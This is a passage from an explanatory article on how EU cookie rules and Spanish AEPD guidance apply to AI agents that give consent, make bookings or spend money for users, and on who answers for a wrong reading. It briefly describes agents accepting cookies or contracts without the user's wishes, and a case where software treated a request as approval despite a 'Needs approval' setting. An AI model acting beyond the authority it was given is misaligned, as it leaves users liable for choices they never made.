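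The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. Under it, sites would not need consent for cookies necessary to provide a service, measure an audience or keep a device secure (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). If a visitor refused other cookies, the site would have to wait four months before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and any provision could change in the talks that follow.

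A browser signal would have been a standing rule that a program could check. Without one, an assistant looking for a hotel will keep encountering cookie banners, and may click "Accept" to reach the prices. If the user never mentioned cookies, that click is hard to see as an indication of the user's wishes. The user could authorise the assistant to answer banners in a certain way, but that consent would be specific and informed only if the user knew enough about the choices.

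In February 2026, Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, warned in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a service such as news. It advises organisations not to let agents give consent automatically without some kind of control.

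### Guidance for organisations and for users

The February guidance is for organisations and excludes domestic use. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office had published a similar analysis earlier, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

The AEPD treats an AI agent as a means of processing data, not a purpose in itself. If a company replaces the employee who arranged its travel with an agent that uses the same services in the same way, the processing is the same and needs no new legal ground. If the agent does more than the employee did, the extra processing needs its own legal ground, and the company must tell people about any new purpose before processing their data for it.

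The guidance also discusses how much data an agent needs to see. To find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Both would complete the task, but asking the organiser exposes far less about the other guests. When processing depends on consent, the AEPD suggests letting people set it separately for different categories of data, processing and recipients, and change it at any time. It also wants organisations to control when updates to an agent take effect, partly because an update can introduce new processing.

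Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published ten recommendations for individuals on 27 October 2026, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* warns that telling an agent to "review my email and take care of everything" amounts to giving it carte blanche. It tells users to state whom the agent may write to, how much it may spend, what it mustn't touch and when it must stop and ask. But it adds that limits written in an instruction only guide the agent and don't replace permissions and confirmations.

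According to Europa Press's headline, the authority urges people not to give agents permanent authorisations. The guide is slightly less strict. It accepts "always allow" when the user really needs it and understands what it covers. It also recommends checking connected services regularly and whenever the assistant gains new functions. These checks would catch some of the changes that happen without a prompt.

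Much of this is sensible, especially the advice to start with small, reversible tasks. The weakest part is the instruction to read the recipient, amount, date and attachment before every approval, because experiments with approval prompts suggest that many people won't do this for long. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the authority also expects providers to offer, among other things, permissions that a user can understand, a history of the agent's activity and a way to stop the agent immediately.

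### Who answers for a wrong reading

A broad sentence such as "take care of everything" can have opposite effects in the two areas of law. The words are too general to count as specific consent, which is a problem for a provider that relies on them to use personal data. But they also appear to leave the choice to the assistant, which is a problem for a user who wrote them and now wants to get out of a hotel booking.

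The AEPD tells individuals that they may be responsible for actions they allowed an agent to take. Its guidance for organisations lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat to manage. These positions are compatible, since a private user may owe a hotel money for a booking while a company remains responsible for the personal data its agent used to make it.

If an employee makes the Lisbon request through an agent supplied by their employer, the employer is normally the controller and can't pass that role to the model. An outside company that runs the agent for the employer is normally a processor. The employer also has to watch for uses of the data that go beyond its own purposes, such as retraining a model. Separately, the travel policy may decide whether the employee gets the €240 back, but a hotel that has never seen the policy can usually still expect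 payment from whoever it reasonably believed was the customer.

There is a good argument that, between a private user and a provider, the loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the misreading. A user who chose "always allow" for payments could have prevented it in a few seconds by typing a price limit. The case is different if the user selected "Needs approval" and the software treated the request itself as approval, as happened with the Claude chatbot's email draft. If that action had been a payment, the provider's log would have been the user's best evidence.
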